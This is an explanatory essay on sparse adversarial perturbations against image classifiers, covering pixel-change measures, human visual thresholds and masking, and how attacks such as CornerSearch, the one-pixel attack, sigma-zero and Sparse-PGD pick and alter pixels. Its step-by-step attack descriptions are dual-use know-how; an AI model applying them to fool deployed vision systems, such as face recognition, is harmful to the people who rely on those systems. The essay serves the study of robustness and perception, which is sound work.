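# The visibility of sparse adversarial perturbations in images

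## What is a sparse adversarial perturbation, and what would make it imperceptible?

A sparse adversarial perturbation changes a few pixels of a digital image, leaving the rest unchanged, and makes an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, give the wrong answer. Limiting the number of changed pixels doesn't limit how much each one changes, so the perturbation can still be visible. A single white dot on a dark coat, for example, is easy to see. Some researchers nevertheless call such changes imperceptible, reasoning that nobody will notice a handful of pixels among thousands. Whether the word fits depends on how one measures the size of a change and on what a viewer must fail to notice.

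### Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a grey image, each pixel holds one number for its brightness, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. A colour image has three channels, red, green and blue, so each pixel holds three numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each image is 32 by 32, with 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers.

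An image classifier takes in these numbers and outputs one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes such a network as computing a score between 0 and 1 for every label, with the scores adding up to 1. The label with the highest score is the network's answer, so an attacker succeeds by pushing the score of a wrong label above that of the right one.

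In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that very small changes to an image can make a network mislabel it, and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered image. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that made the network choose that label while keeping every pixel within the legal range. They found one for every image they tried, and a network called AlexNet labelled a whole set of their altered photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though that noise made the digits hard for a person to read.

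A sparse adversarial perturbation concentrates its changes in a few pixels, whereas a dense one makes small changes across much of the image. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows a photograph that is misclassified after a change to 0.04% of its pixels, and the altered pixels are clearly visible.

### Four ways to measure a change

Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives a list of changes, one for each number in the image. Papers reduce this list to a single number for its size, usually using one of four measures. For example, if an attacker changes a 4 by 4 grey image on the 0-to-1 scale by brightening one pixel from 0.1 to 0.9 and darkening another from 0.7 to 0.1, the list holds +0.8, −0.6 and fourteen zeros.

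- The L0 size, or pixel count, is the number of entries that differ from zero: 2.
- The L1 size is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.
- The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the list, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.
- The L-infinity size is the largest single change: 0.8.

L1 and L2 both come from the formula $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number and $p$ is 1 or 2. L-infinity is the value the formula approaches as $p$ grows. If the attacker halves every change, the L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes also halve, but the L0 count stays at 2. L0 is therefore not strictly a norm, although papers routinely call it one.

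Two other changes to the same small image show what each size leaves out.

| Change to the 4 by 4 image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel up by 0.8, another down by 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The same two pixels, each moved by 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| All sixteen pixels, each moved by 0.0875 | 16 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.0875 |

The first two rows change the same number of pixels, but in one a nearly black pixel turns nearly white, while in the other both pixels shift by less than three steps out of 255. The first and third rows have the same L1 size, but the first concentrates the change in two pixels and the third spreads it over all sixteen. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) starts from the fact that a limit on L1 size restricts the total change an attacker may make without restricting how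 it is distributed across the image.

Which of two changes is smaller can also depend on how size is measured. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calculated all four sizes for pairs of MNIST digits. A certain 3 and a certain 7 differ in 63 pixels, with an L1 size of 35.0 and an L2 size of 4.86. A 7 and a 9 differ in more pixels (91), but the difference has a smaller L1 size (19.9) and L2 size (3.21). The L-infinity sizes are nearly equal, at 1.0 for one pair and 0.996 for the other.

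### Counting pixels or counting channels

In a grey image every pixel is one number, so there is only one way to count changes. In a colour image every pixel has three channel values, and papers count either changed pixels or changed values. Croce and Hein count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels has changed. Carlini and Wagner do the same, because they see no sense in a measure that lets an attacker alter one colour channel of a pixel and not another. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) count channel values instead in *$\sigma$-zero*, an attack that searches for the smallest possible L0 size. Their attack can alter each value independently, so it has 3,072 places to make a change in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1,024 for an attack that counts pixels.

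The same number can therefore describe quite different perturbations. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) prepared one perturbation that alters all three channels of 96 scattered pixels and another that alters only the red channel of 288 scattered pixels. The paper counts channel values, so both have an L0 size of 288, although the second changes three times as many pixels. In general, a count of *k* channel values can correspond to anywhere from *k*/3 to *k* pixels. Percentages are ambiguous in the same way, since altering one channel in each of ten CIFAR-10 pixels changes about 1% of the pixels but only about 0.3% of the channel values.

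### What a few extreme pixels look like

Image engineers have long called isolated specks like these salt-and-pepper noise. It consists of single pixels with extreme values, white or black in a grey image, scattered over an otherwise intact picture. Faulty sensor elements and transmission errors both cause it. In the faint grain of a photograph taken in poor light, by contrast, every pixel is slightly off and none stands out.

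Sparse attacks that limit only the number of altered pixels tend to produce something like salt-and-pepper noise, except that a search, not chance, determines which pixels change. Croce and Hein's search begins by changing one pixel at a time. For a grey image it tries only pure black and pure white at each position, which comes to 1,568 trial images for one MNIST digit. For a colour image it tries the eight extreme colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. Croce and Hein note that an attack of this type in effect tests how a classifier copes with failed pixels or dirt on a windscreen.

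### The inspector

Szegedy and colleagues used small changes mainly to expose errors in the classifier, not to hide the changes from viewers. A tiny change to a photograph does not normally alter what the photograph shows, so if the label changes, the classifier must be at fault.

Security researchers have a second reason. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a person who wears a disguise at an airport. If a guard recognises the disguise, the guard can simply detain the person, and it no longer matters much what the face-recognition system makes of the face. An adversarial image is dangerous, on this view, because people do not recognise it as one. Sen and colleagues call the person on guard the inspector: someone who picks out suspicious items before they reach the classifier. (How often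 such a person is actually on duty is a separate question.)

Norton and Qi (2017), in *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, a teaching tool for generating attacks on digits, describe the goal as a misclassified input that looks only slightly altered to a human viewer. They then formalise it as the misclassified input closest to the original under some chosen norm. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise says that the two pictures seem identical to the human eye or, in mathematical terms, that the norm of their difference is very small. Only an experiment can show whether a small norm means that people see no difference.

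Few papers had connected pixel norms to human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. Of these 27, about 20% assumed that norms match human perception but offered no evidence, about 30% gave no justification, and about 50% used norms because other papers did. Carlini and Wagner, for example, relied on earlier work for the view that norms approximate human perception reasonably well. They conceded that no such measure is perfect and left the search for a better one to others.

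A survey of stated reasons cannot show that the norms fit badly, and Sen and colleagues went on to test that with human participants. The published version of their study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes two ways a limit on the norm can go wrong. The limit may exclude changes that people would overlook, so that defenders never prepare for them. For example, Sharif and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 picture that looks much the same after a slight rotation or shift, though at least 3,010 of its 3,072 channel values have changed. The limit may also admit changes that people spot at once, such as bright specks under a limit on the pixel count, so that defenders spend their effort on attacks that an inspector would have caught anyway.

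### Three senses of imperceptible

Even with a perfect measure of visibility, "imperceptible" would remain ambiguous, because attackers need different things from the people who look at their images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker may do to the input, and three of its categories match meanings of "imperceptible" that the literature tends to conflate.

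The strictest sense is *invisible side by side*, meaning that a person who compares the original with the altered image sees no difference. A weaker sense is *unsuspicious alone*, meaning that a person who sees only the altered image finds nothing wrong with it. The third sense, *meaning-preserving*, allows an obvious change as long as people still give the image its original label. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate it with someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or re-films the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see that the picture has been altered, but they put up with it.

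An altered image can look natural on its own but visibly different from the original. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, describe attacks that recolour parts of a photograph that would look natural in many colours, such as a background wall. Someone who sees only the new version has no reason to object to a green wall, but the change is plain next to the original. A dozen white dots on a photograph of a cat are noticeable even without the original, but everyone can still recognise the cat. An image can also look natural but lose its original meaning, as when a few well-placed strokes turn a handwritten 3 into a tidy 8. Even a sparse change can alter the meaning of a small enough image. Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in digit images, aiming to mislead people as well as the classifier, and people then gave the original label only 3% of the time.

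Each sense of "imperceptible" needs its own kind of experiment, and results from one do not carry over to another. Researchers test the side-by-side sense by showing people pairs of images. In *IAP* (2025), which presents an attack confined to a small patch of the image, 28 participants viewed 20 pairs each and either said which picture was adversarial or answered "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". They identified 4.2% of the IAP patches and 94.5% of those from a comparison method. Because participants who saw nothing could answer "both look clean", guessing did not push the score towards 50%, as it would if they had to choose one picture.

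To test the second sense, researchers show participants one image at a time. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) had 330 people judge 50 images each as perturbed or not. In a similar test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants identified 42% of the altered images when each value could change by up to 16 steps out of 255, and 27.4% when it could change by up to 8. Such detection rates are of little use without the rate at which the same people flagged untouched images, because wary participants flag clean photographs too. Fazlija and colleagues build this comparison into their definition. People rate how modified an image looks, and an attack passes only if its average rating is within a set tolerance (0.2 in their study) of the average for real images. Keeping the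 original label is a separate condition. In their study of 346 participants, all six attacks tested failed to look unmodified. None of these attacks was sparse; three altered colours and three used image-generating models.

Testing the meaning-preserving sense takes only a labelling task. Sharif and colleagues showed original and altered images to separate groups of participants and had them choose one of ten labels. If the groups disagreed, the images could not be perceptually similar. Sen and colleagues objected that people notice a small change in a normal-sized picture well before they would call it something else, so agreement on the label is weak evidence that a change is invisible. Their own participants started from the original image, altered it step by step and stopped when they first noticed a difference. This comes close to testing the side-by-side sense, but Sen and colleagues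 acknowledge that a real inspector may never see the original. The guard at the airport sees only the image that arrives, so the security argument requires the *unsuspicious alone* sense, which neither study tested.

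## When does the eye notice a few changed pixels?

A person sees a changed pixel if it differs enough from its surroundings. The difference needed depends on how large the pixel looks, how busy the picture is nearby and how the person views it. Vision scientists measured most of these effects decades before the first attacks on neural networks.

### Contrast and its threshold

The contrast of a spot against its background is $C = (B_t - B)/B$, where $B_t$ is the luminance of the spot (the light it sends towards the viewer per unit of area) and $B$ is the luminance of the background. A spot 10% brighter than its background has a contrast of 0.1. The threshold contrast is the smallest contrast that an observer can detect.

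*Human Contrast Threshold and Astronomical Visibility* (Crumey, 2014) models contrast thresholds using measurements that H. Richard Blackwell published in 1946. Blackwell showed 19 highly trained young women with good eyesight discs of light from 0.6 minutes of arc to six degrees across. (A minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree; the full moon spans about 30 minutes.) In ordinary light, each disc appeared in one of eight positions or not at all, and the observer had to say where. The published thresholds are the contrasts that observers detected half the time.

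Ordinary seeing takes more contrast than that. Blackwell's observers felt confident only about discs they detected at least 90% of the time, which took about 1.62 times the threshold contrast. People who have to guess can also do slightly better than chance without being aware of seeing anything. A 1971 follow-up study therefore proposed multiplying thresholds by 2.4 to reach "commonsense seeing". Thresholds also rise with age, and covering 95% of 65-year-olds takes a further factor of 6.92. The two factors multiply to about 17, so an older, casual viewer may entirely miss a change that a trained 20-year-old detects half the time.

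The eye can detect large patterns at very low contrast. In *Contrast masking in human vision*, Legge and Foley (1980) showed three practised observers gratings, which are patterns of soft light and dark stripes, for a fifth of a second. The observers detected a grating six degrees wide at a contrast of about 0.3%, but needed about 0.5% when it was only three quarters of a degree wide.

### Ricco's law

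A small spot needs much more contrast than a wide grating to be seen. Below a certain size, a spot's threshold contrast is inversely proportional to its area (Ricco's law), because the visual system adds up all the light within a small region. A spot with half the area therefore needs twice the contrast.

In *Spatial summation in the human fovea*, Tuten, Cooper and colleagues (2018) measured the size of the region over which the eye pools light at the centre of gaze. Within this region, Ricco's law holds, meaning that the threshold intensity for seeing a spot is inversely proportional to its area. Four experienced observers looked for round green spots, 0.43 to 9.25 minutes of arc across, which appeared for an eighth of a second. With the eye's ordinary optics, Ricco's law held up to an average diameter of 2.95 minutes. When they corrected the blur in each eye and made the spot follow the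 eye's movements, the limit was still 2.41 minutes, about five times the width of a single light receptor. They concluded that nerve cells beyond the receptors do most of the pooling. Above the limit, extra area still lowered the threshold, but by less. In the corrected condition, the threshold was roughly proportional to the area to the power −0.41.

*Optimising the glaucoma signal/noise ratio by mapping changes in spatial summation* notes that the limit varies with the distance from the centre of gaze, the amount of light reaching the retina and how long the spot lasts.

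Ricco's law also explains why people can see a speck, such as a star, that is too small to have a visible shape. A smaller speck needs more contrast to be seen, but a white pixel on a dark area has plenty.

### One pixel at two sizes

Suppose a desktop monitor has pixels 0.26 mm wide and the viewer sits 60 cm away. Each pixel spans 0.26/600 radians, or about 1.5 minutes of arc. A CIFAR-10 picture shown at one screen pixel per image pixel is about 8 mm wide, so anyone inspecting it will enlarge it. If it is enlarged four times in each direction, each image pixel becomes a block of 16 screen pixels that is about 1 mm wide and spans about 6 minutes of arc.

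| One image pixel, seen from 60 cm | At original size | Enlarged four times |
|---|---|---|
| Width in minutes of arc | 1.5 | 6 |
| Area in square minutes of arc | 2.2 | 36 |
| Image pixels per degree | 40 | 10 |
| Area relative to the region of full summation (6.8 square minutes) | one third | five times |

Enlarging the picture to four times its width and height takes a pixel from well inside the region where Ricco's law holds to well outside it. If the law held throughout, sixteen times the area would cut the threshold contrast to a sixteenth. With the limits and slope that Tuten and colleagues measured, the threshold falls only to between a fifth and a sixth. A pixel that had to be 30% brighter than its background at the original size would need to be only 5% or 6% brighter. This estimate is rough because the experiment used round green flashes on a dim background. It also assumes that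 the software enlarges the picture by repeating pixels. Software that blends neighbouring pixels spreads the speck out and weakens its contrast.

Changed pixels are harder to see on a sharper screen. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2024) gives the example of a tablet that shows 65 pixels per degree from 35 cm away. One of its pixels spans about 0.9 minutes of arc and has well under half the area of the monitor pixel, so by Ricco's law it needs about 2.6 times the contrast to be seen. The specks in an altered image can therefore be easy to see in an enlarged figure but hard to find on a tablet.

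Changed pixels are easier to notice with more viewing time. For brief exposures, halving the duration doubles the intensity needed for detection. More time also lets the viewer look around, which helps because the eye resolves less detail away from the centre of gaze. Ashraf and colleagues slid a display towards and away from 18 observers to find the finest patterns they could resolve. At the centre of gaze the average limit was 94 pixels per degree, well above the 60 that engineers usually assume. Ten degrees to the side, it was 2.3 times lower, or about 41. A photograph 1,000 pixels wide on the desktop monitor spans about 24 degrees, so specks near its edges may go unnoticed until the viewer looks there. The enlarged CIFAR-10 picture spans only three degrees, so nearly all of it falls close to the centre of gaze.

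The threshold also depends on other conditions. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines 18 sets of measurements into one model of contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the threshold contrast. Sensitivity depends on the brightness and colour of the background and on the size of the pattern. It falls with age, when the surrounding area has a different brightness, and at short viewing distances, where the eye focuses less accurately. It is higher with two eyes than with one.

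### Texture, edges and the odd one out

These thresholds apply to plain backgrounds. A busy background raises them, an effect known as visual masking. Legge and Foley measured it by adding a second grating, the masker, behind the signal, the grating that observers had to detect. Each trial showed the masker in two brief intervals, and the observer had to choose which one also contained the signal.

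Once the masker's contrast exceeded about 3%, the signal's threshold rose roughly as the 0.6 power of that contrast, so doubling the contrast raised the threshold by about half. But when the masker had only 0.4% contrast and stripes as wide as the signal's, observers detected the signal at about two fifths of its usual threshold. A little variation in the background can therefore make a change easier to see.

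Masking also depends on scale. It was strongest when the masker's stripes were as wide as the signal's, and fell to about half that strength when they were half as wide. So the gentle shading of a sky should do little to hide a sharp speck, while gravel or fur, with detail about as fine as the speck, should hide it better.

How well a background hides changed pixels depends on its regularity as well as its contrast. *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019) compares a pattern of regular oblique bars with a patch of random noise. The bars have the higher contrast, yet the noise hides changes better. According to the survey, the visual system easily predicts a regular structure, so a departure from it stands out. Simple edges also hide changes less well than their contrast suggests, because viewers know what a clean outline should look like. *A JND-Based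 Pixel-Domain Algorithm and Hardware Architecture for Perceptual Image Coding* (Wang, Tran and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that a texture can hide about three times as much noise as an image of simple edges with similar detail.

A uniform field is the extreme case of a predictable background. Wu and colleagues show a faint bar that is visible on plain black but almost disappears among gratings. A lone white pixel on a plain wall has nothing to mask it, and it is also the only thing there that differs from its neighbours. Such an item draws attention, an effect psychologists call "pop-out". People find one red dot among fifty green dots about as quickly as among five. The same white pixel in a patch of gravel is one bright point among many. Croce and Hein's sigma-map relies on this difference by limiting each pixel's change according to how much the picture varies around it.

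### Colour and brightness

People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour. In *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, sensitivity to red-green and yellow-violet differences was highest for the coarsest patterns in the first experiments, whereas sensitivity to brightness differences peaks at an intermediate scale. A single pixel is about the finest detail an image can hold, so a change only in its hue should be harder to notice than a change in its brightness.

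Estimates differ on how much finer the eye's resolution is for black and white than for colour. *Does Colour Filling-In Account for Colour Perception in Natural Images?* cites older work in which the resolution limit for black and white was about twice that for red and green. Ashraf and colleagues found that at the centre of gaze the limit was 94 pixels per degree for black and white, 89 for red-green patterns and only 53 for yellow-violet. They did not match the colours in brightness for each observer, so slight brightness differences may have helped some people see the red-green patterns. The gap is wider away from the centre. Ten degrees out, the limits for both kinds of colour pattern had fallen nearly fivefold, about twice as much as the limit for black and white.

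Few sparse attacks benefit from this weakness, because extreme colours usually differ from their surroundings in brightness as well as hue. A yellow pixel on a dark coat, for example, is also brighter than the coat. Black-and-white texture may also be a poor place to hide a change of hue. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), which presents a program for predicting visible differences, cites earlier experiments in which variation in colour hid brightness patterns, but variation in brightness made colour patterns easier to detect.

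### Predicting a threshold for every pixel

Engineers who compress images compute each pixel's just noticeable difference, the largest error it can have before someone sees it, from the image itself. Chou and Li published the classic model in 1995, and Wang and colleagues describe it in full. The model computes two thresholds for each pixel, one from the brightness of its surroundings and one from their contrast, and uses the larger.

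The brightness threshold depends on $L$, a weighted average of the grey levels around the pixel in a window of 5 by 5:

$$T_{\text{brightness}} = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{L/127}\right) + 3 & \text{if } L \le 127 \\ \frac{3}{128}(L - 127) + 3 & \text{if } L > 127 \end{cases}$$

This comes to 20 grey levels out of 255 on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. A demonstration by Wu and colleagues is consistent with the figure for black. On a black patch, viewers could not see a central region raised by 5 levels and could hardly see one raised by 15, but most of them easily saw a rise of 30.

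The contrast threshold depends on $G$, the largest difference in grey level across the pixel in any of four directions:

$$T_{\text{contrast}} = (0.0001L + 0.115)\,G + 0.5 - 0.01L$$

If a pixel's surroundings average 127 and are perfectly even, $G$ is 0 and the brightness threshold of 3 applies. If the average is the same but the pixel sits on a straight edge where the grey level jumps by 100, the contrast threshold is 12, so the model allows a change four times as large.

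With these settings, the threshold stays below 34 levels in any picture, even where pure black meets pure white. An attack that turns a mid-grey pixel white changes it by 128 levels. That is more than forty times the threshold in an even area, and it exceeds the threshold however much texture or edge surrounds the pixel.

Later models refine Chou and Li's formula. Yang and colleagues add the two thresholds, subtract an allowance for their overlap, and reduce the masking effect at edges to a tenth. Wu and colleagues raise the threshold where the structure is irregular. The original formula is still in use. For example, *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), a paper on hiding messages in images, bases its visibility map on Chou and Li's work.

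Maps of this kind are computed from the original picture alone, so they give a pixel the same threshold whether it changes by itself or together with all its neighbours. By Ricco's law, a lone pixel at its original size needs more contrast to be visible than a patch does. Compression errors usually affect many neighbouring pixels, so a map designed for compression probably sets the threshold too low for a single pixel. The formula's parameters are also set for particular viewing conditions. Wang and colleagues note that three of them should rise with viewing distance, but the standard settings don't account for someone who zooms in.

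*ColorVideoVDP* splits both pictures into layers of coarse and fine detail and compares the layers, accounting for masking. Such a method can reflect a speck's size as well as its brightness. However, *ColorVideoVDP* does not model how brightness variation makes colour patterns easier to see.

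## Why do attacks that minimise the pixel count leave visible specks?

An attack that minimises the pixel count searches for the change with the smallest L0 size, meaning the fewest changed pixels, that makes the classifier wrong. The only other condition is that every value stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image. Each changed pixel counts the same, however large the change, so turning a mid-grey pixel white adds no more to the count than brightening it slightly. The larger change normally has far more effect on the classifier, so an attacker who wants to change few pixels has good reason to make it.

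### Why extreme colours pay

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear classifier. Call the score of the right label minus the score of the best wrong label the margin, $m$. In a linear classifier, changing the $i$-th pixel value by $\delta_i$ lowers the margin by $w_i\delta_i$, where $w_i$ is a fixed weight for that pixel:

$$m(x+\delta) = m(x) - \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

The classifier errs once the pixels' combined contributions exceed the original margin. Each pixel contributes separately, in proportion to how far it moves in the right direction, so it contributes most at an end of its range, white if its weight is positive and black if it is negative. In a colour image the same holds for each of the three channels, so the best colour for a pixel has every channel at 0 or 1. These eight colours are the corners of the cube of possible colours whose axes are red, green and blue.

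Suppose the margin is 3.0 and a mid-grey pixel, at 0.5, has a weight of 5. Turning it white gains 2.5, which is not enough, so the attack needs a second pixel like it. A nearly black pixel, at 0.1, with the same weight can rise by 0.9 and gain 4.5, which is enough on its own. An attack that minimises the pixel count will therefore change the one dark pixel rather than the two grey ones, and the larger change in brightness leaves a conspicuous white dot on a dark area.

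Extreme colours are not necessary, though. Changing each of the two mid-grey pixels by slightly more than 0.3 would be enough to exceed the margin, and the pixel count would still be 2. But because the attack changes so few pixels, each must still change by about 77 levels out of 255, more than twice the largest change that Chou and Li's visibility model allows anywhere.

An attacker who minimises the L2 size instead would spread the change. If the image had a hundred pixels with a weight of 5, moving each by slightly more than 0.006, or about 1.5 levels, would be enough. The L2 size would be 0.06, compared with 0.42 for the two pixels that move by 0.3. (A cap on how far each pixel may move also forces the attacker to use more of them.)

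A linear approximation can be fairly accurate even though neural networks are not linear. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and tracked the raw score of the wrong label. On the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the score rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9. The relationship may be less linear when a pixel changes across its whole range.

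*SparseFool* (2018) examines an earlier attack that minimises the L1 size of the change and ignores the valid range of pixel values. L1 adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, so in a linear classifier the whole change goes into the pixel with the largest weight, where each unit of change has the most effect. In practice, the attack concentrated its changes in a few pixels with very large values, many of them outside the valid range. After clipping to the range 0 to 255, the altered images fooled the network only 13% of the time, because the attack depended on values that no image can hold.

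Attacks also push most changes to the limit when the permitted range is narrow. *GreedyPixel* (2025) analyses 1,000 adversarial images from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The attacks could change each value by at most 4 levels out of 255, and about 70% of the changes were exactly at that limit. This supports the corner argument but leaves room for exceptions.

### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch attack changes pixels to colours at the corners of the colour cube. It needs only the classifier's output scores and has four steps.

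1. The program tries each corner colour at every pixel, which makes 8,192 trial images for a CIFAR-10 picture. If the classifier mislabels any of them, the search ends with a single changed pixel.
2. Otherwise the program ranks the trial images. For each wrong label, it sorts them by how far they raise that label's score relative to the right one. One further list ranks them by the best wrong label, whichever that is.
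3. The program then combines changes. It draws $k$ entries at random from the top $N$ of a list and applies them all to the original image. Entry $i$ has probability $(2N - 2i + 1)/N^2$, so with $N = 100$ the first entry is 199 times as likely as the last.
4. Starting with $k = 2$, the program draws 1,000 combinations from each list. If none fools the classifier, it raises $k$ by one and repeats, up to a fixed maximum.

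A simpler method would add the most effective pixel, test everything again, then add the next. Croce and Hein rejected it because it takes too long and can't undo a poor early choice. Random combinations of pixels don't depend on one another, so the classifier can process them in large batches.

CornerSearch changed very few pixels:

| Images | Pixels per image | Median pixels changed | Share of the image | Success rate |
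|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 0.9% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 50,176 | 50 | 0.1% | 93.3% |

Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the labels merged into nine broad classes. The test on it covered only 89 photographs, while the other two drew on 1,000 images each. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a median of 11 pixels against the same CIFAR-10 network.

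Croce and Hein describe the changed pixels as clearly visible. They say this happens because nothing constrains how each pixel changes, so it usually ends up a completely different colour from its neighbours. In their sample pictures from three kinds of attack, the attack that limited only the pixel count changed the fewest pixels, but its changes were the easiest to recognise.

The search method partly determines how bright the specks are. CornerSearch never tries a colour between the original and a corner, so in the example above it would move both mid-grey pixels by 0.5 even though 0.3 would be enough. An attacker could then shrink the changes it finds as far as possible while still fooling the classifier, without raising the pixel count. The specks would become fainter, but the example suggests they would often remain far above the threshold.

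### Other ways of choosing the colours

CornerSearch uses extreme colours by design. The one-pixel attack can use any colour, so it is a better test of whether large changes arise when the search is free to avoid them. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched with differential evolution, using a population of 400 candidates. Each candidate holds five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. In every generation, the program makes a new candidate for each old one by combining others in the population, and keeps whichever of the two fools the classifier better. The search runs for at most 100 generations. The score depends on a label's probability, not on how far the new colour is from the old one.

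On the standard CIFAR-10 test images, changing a single pixel fooled three networks in 23%, 35% and 31% of cases. The rates were 64% to 73% on a version of the dataset with added noise and other distortions. On 150 ImageNet photographs of 227 by 227 pixels, the rate was 16%.

The changes were large, averaging 123, 133 and 145 levels out of 255 per colour channel for the three CIFAR-10 networks and 158 for the ImageNet network. If every channel jumped to 0 or 255 at random, the average change would be 127.5, whatever the original image. The search chose changes of about this size, though the averages don't show whether individual channels reached 0 or 255.

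Su and colleagues presented the attack as a way to hide changes to an image. They argued that no earlier method could guarantee that a change would be imperceptible, and that the direct remedy was to modify as few pixels as possible. Their figures give this some support for larger images, where they circled the altered pixels in red to help readers find them. A CIFAR-10 image has about a fiftieth as many pixels, so one bright pixel takes up far more of it.

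The later paper *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) uses the same kind of search on the same three types of network but also penalises distortion. Its attack alters five pixels, by an average of 19 levels per channel. In the sample pictures, few or none of these pixels are noticeable, and the result looks similar to the one-pixel version or better, despite the higher pixel count. A change of 19 levels would still exceed Chou and Li's threshold on an even mid-grey area, so whether the pixels are visible depends on where they lie.

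Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with every pixel free to change and fixes them one at a time. In each round, it runs their L2 attack on the pixels still free to change. It then estimates how much each one contributes by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to that pixel. The attack resets the pixel with the lowest estimate to its original value and keeps it there. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer fool the classifier by changing only the remaining pixels.

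This attack does limit the size of the changes, because its L2 step keeps the total change small. In the example with two mid-grey pixels, it would change each by about 0.3 instead of 0.5. But each time it withdraws a pixel, the rest have to change more, until a handful of pixels carry the whole change. It altered an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10 when the target was a randomly chosen wrong label. On 299 by 299 ImageNet photographs, it needed 48 pixels when any wrong label would do and 410 for a chosen one.

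Carlini and Wagner judged the altered digits visually noticeable. They also ran the plain L2 attack on the same digits and network, and could tell almost none of the results from the originals. Since the classifier and the pictures were identical, the difference comes from the measure that the attack minimises. An older method, the saliency-map attack, sets each value it picks to an extreme, 0 or 255.

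### σ-zero and Sparse-PGD

More recent attacks are faster and need fewer changes, but the best known of them still leave magnitude free. σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, requires only that each value stay between 0 and 1. It minimises a smooth stand-in for the L0 count, because the count itself jumps from 0 to 1 and gives a search no slope to follow. Each change $\delta_i$ adds

$$\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

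to the total. A change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.9 adds 0.999. Beyond about 0.1, moving a pixel further costs almost nothing.

After each update, a second step resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3, or about 77 levels. The program raises the threshold while the image fools the classifier and lowers it otherwise. In one test, the attack without this step altered a median of 3,070 of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image, most of them slightly. Adding the step cut the median to 32. The step makes the attack sparse by discarding the small changes, which a viewer would be least likely to see.

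σ-zero changed a median of 5 channel values to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and these can lie in as few as two pixels. Against nine networks with some protection against attacks, the median ranged from 10 to 32. Fooling a more robust classifier therefore takes more specks. Cinà and colleagues show samples and say the changes are clearly visible to the eye. They add that the attack was never meant to hide its changes, and that it is a common misconception that adversarial examples must be invisible. The attack is meant to test whether changing a few values can fool a model.

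*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) splits the perturbation into a mask that marks which pixels may change and a table of how much each would change. The mask limits the number of pixels, but only the valid colour range limits the amounts. At each step, the program moves the amounts by a fixed distance in whichever direction increases the classifier's error, however slight the effect. An amount that keeps moving in the same direction therefore keeps changing until the colour reaches 0 or 1.

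By changing 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.9% to zero. Zhong and Liu say that such perturbations remain perceptible despite the small number of pixels because their magnitude is unconstrained. They cap the magnitude only in a separate experiment, where the changes are confined to shapes such as a circle or a letter.

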